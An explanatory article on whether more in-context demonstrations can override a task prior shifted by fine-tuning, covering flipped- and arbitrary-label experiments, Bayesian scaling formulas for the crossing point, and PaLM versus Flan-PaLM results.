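# Can more in-context demonstrations override a task prior shifted by fine-tuning?

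## In-context learning, task priors and the label tests that set them against each other

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each example, usually called a demonstration but also a "shot" or "exemplar", consists of an input and its label. For instance, to classify a film review, someone can give the model eight labelled reviews followed by the unlabelled one, and the next word the model produces is its predicted label. Many-shot prompting uses dozens to thousands of demonstrations.

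In-context learning comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model is called a base model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its weights. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that models are often fine-tuned so that they can do a task without demonstrations, which reduces the compute each query needs. They also point out that fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

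Two kinds of fine-tuning matter most here. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, paired with the desired answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great", with the answer "Positive". Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one answer to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a copy of the model from before the tuning.

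Training of any of these kinds leaves a model with a task prior, the weight it gives to each interpretation of a task before it sees any demonstrations. For film reviews, the prior heavily favours labelling praise "positive". The demonstrations usually agree with the prior, so researchers change the labels until they no longer agree to find out how much the demonstrations affect the model's answers.

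### One prompt with three sets of labels

The table shows three versions of a small prompt, based on the design in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind Wei and Zhou's article of the same name. Only the reviews' labels change between versions. The model has to label the fifth review.

| Review in the prompt | Usual labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
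|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | bar |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | positive | foo |
| The cast is superb throughout. | positive | negative | bar |
| Dull from the first scene. | negative | positive | foo |
| I would happily watch it again. | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer the task prior favours* | positive | positive | neither |
| *Answer the demonstrations favour* | positive | negative | bar |

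With the usual labels, a model's answer of "positive" for a favourable review could come from its prior, the demonstrations or both. When the demonstrations flip the labels, "positive" shows that the model followed its prior, and "negative" that it followed the demonstrations. A model overrides its prior if it gives the demonstrated label more often than the one its prior favours. Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" suggest neither praise nor complaint, so a model can beat chance only by working out from the demonstrations which word goes with which kind of review. A model may manage that and still fail on flipped labels, because attaching a new word to a familiar distinction is easier than using a familiar word against its meaning.

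Accuracy with the usual labels is poor evidence that a model learns anything from demonstrations. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The model scored 90.4% with an instruction alone, which left very little to learn from demonstrations. With eight correctly labelled demonstrations it scored 92.5%, and about nine in ten of its answers stayed the same.

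Even a large gain from demonstrations does not necessarily mean that the model learned from their labels. On a second dataset, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, eight correctly labeled demonstrations raised the model's score from 40.6% to 78.4%, while eight with every label wrong raised it to 71.6%. About four-fifths of the gain therefore did not depend on correct labels. Perhaps the model mainly learned from the demonstrations what an answer should look like.

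Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotion, found that instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models beat their base versions when given 32 demonstrations in the prompt. It concluded that instruction tuning is critical to effective in-context learning. But as Wei and Zhou point out, stronger use of prior knowledge and a better grasp of the demonstrated mapping would both raise such a score. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of them improved.

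### Random labels, and recognising a task versus learning a mapping

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, exposed this ambiguity by randomizing the labels of the demonstrations. They ran six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3 at about 175 billion, with two methods each, which they count as "12 models". The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, they compared prompts with no demonstrations, with correctly labelled demonstrations, and with demonstrations whose labels were drawn at random from the task's label set. Prompts with demonstrations normally had 16.

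Random labels lowered nearly all the models' scores by between 0 and 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the task's labels with random English words reduced the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points, and replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. The demonstrations therefore helped mostly by showing the models the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Min and colleagues concluded that these models did not learn new tasks at test time, if "learning" means capturing the pairing of inputs with labels.

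One of the six models, MetaICL, is directly relevant to fine-tuning because it is GPT-2 Large further trained on many supervised tasks presented with demonstrations. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspected that this kind of training makes a model more likely to rely on the simpler features of a prompt and ignore how inputs are paired with labels. They tested only one small model trained this way, but their suspicion has held up fairly well.

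The general claim has held up less well. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that the averages had hidden large differences between datasets. On a hate-speech dataset with the model GPT-J, the gap between all-correct and all-incorrect labels reached 80 points. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, and the drop on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8. The datasets least affected were largely those on which the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues had also reported a gap of nearly 14 points for one pairing of model and dataset.

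Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with Llama and Falcon models, using every number of demonstrations that fitted into the prompt. They measured the probability given to the correct label as well as accuracy. Where a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse, and they did so on all nine tasks for Llama-2-70B, the most capable model tested. They attributed the earlier result to the use of accuracy, which is a coarse measure, the small number of demonstrations (16), the inclusion of only one large model, and near-chance performance on some of the tasks. Model size cannot fully explain the difference, because Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that models of only about a billion weights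 clearly depended on correct labels in tasks such as hate-speech and sentiment classification.

Random labels also can't show whether a model would follow a consistent rule that contradicts its prior. In a two-class task, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct, so the prompt contains no such rule. A model that keeps giving its usual answers has ignored noise, and only flipped labels test whether it would also ignore a consistent contrary rule.

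Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two processes names. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the look of the inputs and the set of labels, and then applying what pretraining supplied. Task learning means acquiring a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not contain. Formally, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

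p(y | x, input–label pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels),

where x is the test input and y its label. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would leave the prediction unchanged. Random labels measure recognition, on this scheme, and arbitrary labels measure learning. Pan and colleagues reassigned the arbitrary symbols for every prompt, having noticed that even "0" leans towards "negative".

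They ran both tests on 16 datasets with base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, even the smallest models performed above chance, and performance stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. With arbitrary labels, performance rose as either increased. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as labels as they did with the real label words. So more demonstrations help at least large models learn a mapping from inputs to labels, but do little for task recognition, which needs only a few.

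Pan and colleagues concede that the line between task recognition and task learning may not be sharp. A model that seems to learn the labels "foo" and "bar" might be matching the pattern to a concept it already has, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. A result from Kossen and colleagues is harder to explain as recognition. They asked models to tell which of two co-authors of their paper had written a given private message. No pretraining data could have contained the messages, and nearly all the models beat chance. The distinction remains in use, for instance in the related-work discussion of *Beyond Prediction* (2026).

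### Two ways of scoring a flipped-label test

Flipped-label studies score their results in two opposite ways, so their accuracies are easy to misread. Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but not in the test items. A model that follows the demonstrations is therefore marked wrong, and on a two-class task, accuracy below 50% indicates override. Kossen and colleagues flip the test labels too, as do Wang and colleagues, so following the demonstrations counts as correct and accuracy above 50% indicates override.

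| Behaviour on a two-class task | Test labels keep their usual meaning | Test labels flipped too |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prior without error | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| 80% accurate with usual labels, then reverses every answer | 20% | 80% |
| Follows the demonstrations without error | 0% | 100% |

If every answer is one of the two labels, accuracy on the usual labels and accuracy on the flipped labels add up to 100%. Krishna Kumar's SST-2 result with eight flipped demonstrations is 47.4% on the usual labels and 52.6% on the flipped ones. This single result is so close to 50% that it shows a largely neutralised prior but hardly shows the model following the flipped labels. A fall from 90% to 50% is a large effect, but guessing would also score 50%. With three or more classes, the two accuracies need not add up to 100%, because an answer can match neither the usual label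 nor the flipped one.

The same paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and presents this as proof that small models cannot adopt flipped labels. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero by definition for any model and is not evidence about models.

Label balance also needs checking. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then tested them on items of the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. The first scoring convention would count this as a strong override, even though the prompt taught no mapping. When Liu used a mixture of nonsense words as labels, 42 to 67% of the probability went to those words and almost none to the sensible answer. Answering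 "foo" therefore shows only that a model has picked up the list of possible answers, and it has to give "foo" to the right reviews to show that it has learned the mapping.

### Whether the behaviour returns, and what the number means

Suppose that eight demonstrations with flipped labels change a base model's answers but no longer do so after fine-tuning. Eighty or eight hundred might restore the demonstrated behaviour, or performance on the demonstrated labels might level off before the demonstrations override the prior. The crossing point, if it exists, is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated reading becomes as probable as the favoured one. It depends on both how far the prior has moved and how much each demonstration counts. Fine-tuning could alter either, so the crossing point alone is not a reliable measure of entrenchment, meaning how strongly fine-tuning has fixed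 the new prior.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) ask, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, whether training after pretraining changes only the prior over tasks or changes the model's knowledge of each task. If only the prior has changed, the model can still do the task in the demonstrated way, but it takes more demonstrations to override the prior. If the model has lost its knowledge of the task, it no longer predicts the outputs of the demonstrated way well. Each further demonstration is then weaker evidence for that way of doing the task, and the model may do the task badly even after settling on it.

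A wrong answer after eight demonstrations could reflect either a shifted prior or lost knowledge, and even starting to tell them apart requires tracking the model's answers as demonstrations accumulate. Factual questions present a similar ambiguity. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models followed a terse, unsupported false statement in the prompt less often than their base versions did. The gap nearly vanished when a coherent passage made the same false claim, with both versions following it at rates of 0.88 to 1.00, so the first result alone does not show that the tuned models had lost some ability to use the prompt. The parallel is imperfect because these tests used facts rather than labels, and a persuasive passage rather than a longer list of demonstrations.

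## How demonstrations add up against a prior

Attempts to predict the crossing point usually treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of competing hypotheses given new data. The demonstrations are the data, and the hypotheses are different interpretations of the task.

For the flipped film reviews, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the flipped and the usual reading once the demonstrations are in:

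p(flipped | demonstrations) / p(usual | demonstrations) = [p(flipped) / p(usual)] × [p(demonstrations | flipped) / p(demonstrations | usual)]

The first bracket contains the prior odds, which are the task prior written as a ratio. The second contains the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable these demonstrations are on the flipped reading than on the usual one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

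posterior log odds = prior log odds + evidence from the demonstrations

If the demonstrations are independent of one another given the reading, each one adds its own term to the log odds. The log odds are negative when the usual reading is more probable and zero when the two readings are equally probable. They start out negative, and each flipped demonstration raises them until they reach zero, which is the crossing point.

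Suppose the flipped reading has a prior probability of 0.01. Its prior odds are then 1 to 99, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about −4.6. If each demonstration is three times as probable on the flipped reading as on the other, it adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds. The log odds are about −0.2 after four demonstrations and +0.9 after five.

### A law for two tasks

Arora and colleagues turn this sum into a curve that researchers can compare with a model's outputs. Their idealised learner has a fixed set of tasks, a prior probability for each task and, within each task, a probability for every possible example. With two tasks, the expected probability of the next demonstrated answer after N demonstrations is

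p = [ρ₊ P₊^(KN+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(KN+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(KN) + ρ₋ P₋^(KN)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated reading, and ρ₋ is that of its rival. P₊ is the probability of a demonstrated example under the demonstrated reading, and P₋ is the probability of the same example under the rival. P₊ and P₋ don't have to add up to 1 because they are conditioned on different readings.

The fraction is an average of P₊ and P₋, each weighted by the current posterior probability of its reading. When ρ₊ is small, the curve starts close to P₋. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight shifts to the demonstrated reading and the curve levels off at its ceiling, P₊.

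K is an efficiency coefficient that rescales the number of demonstrations, so with K = 2 each demonstration counts as two. It is needed because the derivation assumes one update per demonstration, but a language model processes text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and some demonstrations are more informative than others. In small models that Arora and colleagues trained on synthetic data, K rose roughly with the length of each example.

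The law also assumes that all the demonstrations are identical, because its proof puts all the probability on a single example. Real film reviews vary, and a lukewarm one with a flipped label is weaker evidence than a glowing one with a flipped label. The log odds therefore climb in uneven steps, and two prompts with the same number of demonstrations can fall on opposite sides of the crossing point. The law is best treated as a description of average behaviour, which is also how Arora and colleagues describe the competing formulas.

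The crossing point follows from the weights. The two readings are equally probable when ρ₊ P₊^(KN) equals ρ₋ P₋^(KN). Dividing, taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N* = ln(ρ₋ / ρ₊) / (K ln(P₊ / P₋))

The numerator is the prior log odds in favor of the rival reading. The denominator is the evidence rate, which is how much each demonstration adds. With P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3 and K = 1, the crossing point is 4.2 demonstrations for a prior of 0.01 and 8.4 for a prior of 0.0001. The next table shows both cases.

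| Demonstrations | Prior 0.01: probability of demonstrated reading | Prior 0.01: probability of demonstrated answer | Prior 0.0001: probability of demonstrated reading | Prior 0.0001: probability of demonstrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.306 | 0.0001 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.350 | 0.0009 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.305 |
| 6 | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.068 | 0.341 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 0.891 | 0.396 | 0.538 |
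| 10 | 0.998 | 0.899 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.982 | 0.889 |

Cutting the prior from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Another hundredfold cut, to one in a million, would add about 4.2 more. A prior can therefore become very lopsided without moving the crossing point very far, at least if every demonstration counts as much as the last.

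With the smaller prior, four demonstrations move the log odds nearly halfway to zero but raise the probability of the demonstrated answer only from 0.300 to 0.305. An experimenter who stopped there would probably conclude that the model ignores its demonstrations. The table also shows why, under this law, a prompt with no demonstrations is a poor test of a prior's strength. The two starting probabilities, 0.306 and 0.300, would be hard to tell apart in a real experiment, and the priors become distinguishable only as demonstrations accumulate.

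At the crossing point, where the two readings are equally probable, the probability of the demonstrated answer is halfway between P₊ and P₋, which is 0.6 in this example. That answer becomes more likely than not slightly earlier, at about 3.6 demonstrations with the larger prior. The two points coincide only if P₊ and P₋ add up to 1.

### When later demonstrations count for less

In the two-task law, the hundredth demonstration adds as much evidence as the first. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It starts from a rule that researchers have used to describe how people learn concepts, in which a hypothesis loses log probability in proportion to the number of labels that contradict it. Every demonstration contradicts the favoured hypothesis, so on this rule alone the evidence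 would still grow linearly with the number of demonstrations.

Earlier studies, however, had found that models' predictions improve as a power of the number of examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the avoidable part of the model's error on the Nth demonstration, measured as a negative log probability, is A/N^α, where A and α are constants. Adding this up over all N demonstrations gives approximately A N^(1−α)/(1−α). They write γ for A/(1−α) and take the total as the evidence, so that

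log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log odds before any demonstrations, and it is negative when the prior favours the rival reading. The full formula has another term for activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. Steering shifts the log odds by an amount that does not depend on the demonstrations, and the term vanishes when nobody steers the model. (An earlier equation in the paper has minus signs that, with the usual definition of the sigmoid function, would make demonstrations reduce the probability they are supposed to raise. The final formula has the signs right.)

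Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossing point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

When α is zero, the evidence grows linearly with N and the log odds match the two-task law, with b equal to ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) and γ equal to K ln(P₊/P₋). When α is between 0 and 1, each demonstration adds less than the one before. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the evidence is the square root of N. The first demonstration adds 1 to the log odds, the 21st adds 0.11 and the 85th adds 0.05.

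This has a large effect on the crossing point. The following figures use the same two priors as before, about 0.01 (a starting value of −4.6) and about 0.0001 (a starting value of −9.2). They are illustrations with γ = 1 throughout, not measurements of any model.

| α | N* when b = −4.6 | N* when b = −9.2 | Effect of doubling b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2 times as many |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 19 | 2.5 times as many |
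| 0.5 | 21 | 85 | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 448 | 7,164 | 16 times as many |

The number of demonstrations needed to override a prior isn't proportional to the prior's strength. With α = 0.5, a model that switches to the demonstrated reading after 85 demonstrations needs four times as many as one that switches after 21, but its starting log odds are only twice as far from zero. Its prior probability for the demonstrated reading is a hundred times smaller.

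Crossing points can even rank two models' priors in the wrong order. A model with b = −9.2 and α = 0.25 crosses at 19 demonstrations, while a model with b = −4.6 and α = 0.5 crosses at 21. The second model has the weaker prior but needs more demonstrations because the evidence added by each one shrinks faster. Crossing points compare priors fairly only if the models accumulate evidence in the same way.

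Bigelow and colleagues' formula equates the probability of the demonstrated answer with the probability of the demonstrated reading, so the predicted probability approaches 1 as demonstrations accumulate. This suits their experiments, because they chose tasks where they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations, but it would be less suitable for a task the model does badly. They also acknowledge that they mostly considered choices between two options and that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

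### Three ways fine-tuning could change the curve

Fine-tuning could lower the prior probability of the demonstrated reading, so the curve would start to rise only after more demonstrations. In the two-task law, the whole curve then moves to the right and keeps its shape. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it also stretches, because later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones.

Fine-tuning could also leave the prior unchanged but make each demonstration add less evidence, so the curve rises more slowly. In the two-task law, this happens if K falls or if P₊ and P₋ move closer together. In the other formula, it happens if γ falls or α rises. With α = 0.5 and b = −4.6, halving γ moves the crossing point from 21 to 85, the same change as doubling b.

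Finally, fine-tuning could lower the ceiling by damaging the model's knowledge of the task. Suppose that P₊ falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and P₋ from 0.3 to 0.15. Their ratio is unchanged, so with a prior of 0.01 the crossing point stays at 4.2 demonstrations. But the model will never give the demonstrated answer more than 45% of the time, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

These changes can easily occur together. If P₊ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while P₋ stays at 0.3, the ceiling drops and each demonstration becomes weaker evidence, which moves the crossing point from 4.2 to 6.6. A researcher who measured only the crossing point and assumed nothing else had changed would infer that the prior was about 1 in 1,500, when it was still 1 in 100.

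To separate the three, researchers have to add enough demonstrations to see where the curve levels off. Before that point, a slow rise towards a high ceiling can look much like a faster rise towards a low one. Arora and colleagues note that even when the curves level off, an experiment can at best directly observe the probabilities that tasks give to their own examples. The probabilities that tasks give to each other's examples, such as P₋, can't be observed directly and are easy to overfit. With five tasks, the untied law has 30 values to estimate, not counting K, so Arora and colleagues set many of the unobserved probabilities equal to each other, which reduces the total to 16, including K.

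### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

All of this assumes that models combine a prior with evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The best-known theoretical support is a 2022 proof by Xie and colleagues. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains that the proof concerns an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unseen states. Such a predictor learns from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference if the component models are sufficiently distinguishable and some other conditions hold. The proof does not extend to arbitrary natural-language prompts.

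Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, set out to test the idea on real language models. They use a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Given some observations, its prediction for the next item must equal its prediction for an item further on:

p(item n+1 | first n items) = p(item n+k | first n items), for every k

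They illustrate this with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have been observed. Suppose a model fills in the remaining patients' results one at a time and treats each invented result as real. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so averaged over many repetitions, they should not change the model's prediction. This requirement is called the "martingale property" because mathematicians call a sequence with no expected drift a martingale. A model whose prediction drifts on average violates the property, because it has learned from data it made up.

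Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the simplest test, the models saw 50 outcomes of a coin-like process and continued the sequence. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 outcomes. Most models also showed clear violations when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. On a short text task about symptoms and disease, results were shown only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both had clear violations. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

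That conclusion is reasonable for exact Bayesian inference, but the martingale test requires more of a model than the crossing-point formulas do. The formulas describe how a model responds to demonstrations that someone else supplies, whereas the test has the model respond to a long run of its own outputs. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate over such a run, which is why they used short runs in most of their tests. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it would make at least one in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs.

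The violations still matter, because a single number can summarise a list of demonstrations only if their order makes little difference. There is other evidence that order matters, since Kossen and colleagues found that models weight a demonstration by its position in the prompt, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) note in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. The same fifty demonstrations may therefore carry a different amount of evidence when reordered.

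In a later experiment, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern of drift. They objected that the earlier tasks were artificial, so they used ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It could also come from feedback between the model and its own earlier answers, so we can infer little from it about how the model would learn a new mapping from demonstrations.

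The most favourable evidence comes from Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025). In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, they showed models sequences of biased coin flips and compared the probability the models gave to "heads" with the correct Bayesian estimate. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Base models kept giving heads a probability of around 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different figure. Flips had more influence than the statement. As few as three brought the estimates much closer to the true rate, although 100 did not bring them all the way.

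Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives every flip the same weight, matched the general shape of the models' estimates but didn't fully explain them. A version that discounted older flips fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that the models' main weakness was a poor prior and that their updating was broadly sound. They were describing the models' predictions, not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

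The discounting could matter for many-shot prompting, because old demonstrations that have lost their weight can't add to the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, a flip three places back counted about 68% as much as the latest one, but only about 10% as much in the instruction-tuned version. Gemma-2-2B also discounted old flips faster after instruction tuning, but Mistral-7B discounted them more slowly, so these three pairs of models don't show a consistent effect. Discounting isn't necessarily a mistake, because recent flips deserve more weight when the coin might change, as it did in this experiment. In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the initial prior fades along with the old flips, so faster discounting would not by itself protect a prior from contrary demonstrations.

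Estimating a coin's bias also differs from following flipped labels. The estimate moves along a continuous scale, and nothing in the model's training gives "heads" a meaning that contradicts the sequence, whereas flipped labels require the model to use "negative" for praise. Good updating on coin flips is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that a model will update well on flipped labels.

In more recent tests, models also updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench* (2026), models predicted the next flip of a coin over 100 turns. Their predictions usually moved towards the coin's true bias, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently became overconfident. If label demonstrations behave similarly, the evidence rate will differ between models for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

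In the newest study, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional protein classes, fixed the prior in advance and compared models' stated beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer after each simulated measurement. They report that models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly, and when they could run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. Older findings of failure therefore don't establish the limits of current models. But working out a posterior step by step is different from giving a label straight after a list of demonstrations, so a model that can do the calculation may not follow Bayes' rule when it gives a label.

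The mixed results can be reconciled if models are approximately Bayesian on average but not on every prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should handle uncertainty, describes such a hypothesis from Chlon and colleagues. A language model encodes the position of every token, so its individual predictions depend on the order of the examples, but its aggregate performance may still match a Bayesian benchmark. If so, the crossing-point formulas have a fair chance of working when researchers average over many selections and orderings of demonstrations, as Bigelow and colleagues did. They would be much less reliable for predicting how a model will respond to a single prompt.

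Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they explicitly decline to claim a proof, and formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about as well. They add that current models may be unable to do Bayesian reasoning over everything in a web-scale training set, but might still behave in an approximately Bayesian way. Bigelow and colleagues' formula is also only partly Bayesian, because it adds prior and evidence according to Bayes' rule but takes the exponent α from earlier measurements.

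If models aren't Bayesian, the formulas can still describe a curve accurately, but it would be less certain what the fitted numbers mean. A fitted prior would be the starting value that best reproduces the curve, and not necessarily something the model stores or fine-tuning changes directly. A finding that fine-tuning changed "only the prior" therefore needs other evidence, because another formula might fit the same answers with a change in something else.

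## Flipped and arbitrary labels before and after instruction tuning

Some other evidence comes from testing a model with flipped and arbitrary labels before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning strengthens only the prior for the usual label meanings, the tuned model should do worse than before with flipped labels and about as well with arbitrary ones.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran both tests on PaLM, a Google language model, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and on Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned counterpart. These models are now old, but later flipped-label studies still start from this comparison.

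### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Wei and colleagues used seven tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), financial sentiment (FP), hate speech (ETHOS), duplicate questions (QQP), subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ), question types (TREC) and whether one text follows from another (RTE). Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations per class, for a total of 32 in a two-class task, and they tested 100 items from each dataset. Scores below 50% indicate that the demonstrations overrode the prior.

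The flipped-label comparison covers five of the seven tasks, although the captions mention six. Wei and colleagues left out TREC because it has six classes, and RTE because its prompts were too long for PaLM. With all the demonstrations flipped, PaLM's average accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model went below chance. Sampling error can't explain the 31%, because an average over 500 test items has a margin of only about 4 points. Flan-PaLM followed the flipped labels less than PaLM did on every dataset and at every size.

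When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM scored higher on average than PaLM. The gain was largest in the smallest model. Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B.

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of arbitrary-label demonstrations. With one per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets, far below guessing between "foo" and "bar". They suspected the model was answering with a word other than these two labels. The problem disappeared with two or more demonstrations per class, so whatever tendency caused it was easy to override.

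Larger base models gained more from extra arbitrary-label demonstrations than smaller ones did. Some tasks seemed to need a minimum model size. With eight demonstrations per class on RTE, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance and PaLM-540B was well above it. On hate speech, the same rise from near chance came between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On SST-2 and three other tasks, even small models beat chance with few demonstrations.

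### Does the contrast show a stronger prior?

Flan-PaLM learned mappings to arbitrary labels at least as well as PaLM on average, so its failure with flipped labels suggests a problem specific to labels that already have a meaning, rather than a general weakness in learning from demonstrations.

In terms of log odds, if tuning had increased the evidence and left the prior alone, Flan-PaLM would have followed flipped labels more often than PaLM. It followed them less often, so the prior must have moved further against the flipped labels than the evidence moved towards them. Wei and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the prior and the learning of mappings, but strengthens the prior more.

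This argument assumes that a demonstration labelled "foo" teaches the model a mapping as well as one labelled "negative" does. Flan-PaLM's training gives a reason to doubt this. Its tuning data included demonstrations, labelled with ordinary words in their ordinary sense. A model trained on such prompts can usually get the answer from the meaning of the labels without checking how the demonstrations pair them with inputs. It could therefore learn to pay less attention to the pairing when the labels are meaningful, which is close to what Min and colleagues suspected of MetaICL. When the labels are arbitrary, the model can't get the answer from their meaning.

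On that explanation, tuning would lower the evidence rate for meaningful labels and might not change the starting odds at all. The arbitrary-label test couldn't detect the difference. Wei and colleagues leave room for both possibilities, since they write that tuning either makes models rely more on their priors or gives them more priors. (Symbol tuning, a later method, replaces the natural-language labels in the training data with arbitrary ones.)

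The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 28 points higher than PaLM-8B on SST-2 but 23 points lower on SUBJ. Wei and colleagues report that Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM with arbitrary labels on SST-2, QQP, RTE and ETHOS. RTE had no flipped-label test, so the other three datasets are the ones that clearly show instruction-tuned models learning arbitrary labels better but overriding the prior less well. On SUBJ, the smallest tuned model was worse at both. Weaker learning from demonstrations could explain this without any change in the prior.

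Nearly all the models did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones, and for one mid-sized OpenAI model the difference on SST-2 was 74 points. A gap between the two tests is therefore not necessarily an effect of tuning. The change from PaLM to Flan-PaLM supports the stronger-prior explanation, rather than the fact that Flan-PaLM did well with arbitrary labels and poorly with flipped ones.

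Another possible cause is overlap between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. If the tuning data contained sentiment classification, the model might have learned to favor the usual labels for that task in particular. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes a design that could separate this from a general effect. One model is tuned on a mixture that includes the target task, a second on a closely related task instead, and two others on more distant tasks. Testing four such models with flipped labels would show whether resistance is confined to tasks close to those in the tuning data.

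A stronger prior is still the simplest explanation for the results on the three datasets that show the full contrast. But the experiment can't distinguish between a prior that starts further from zero and a tendency to give less weight to demonstrations that contradict the prior.

### The effect of size

In the same paper, model size had a large effect on whether flipped labels overrode the task prior. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, while small models' scores changed little. Reversing every answer would have given text-davinci-002 a score of 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. The largest base GPT-3 model fell to chance but not below it.

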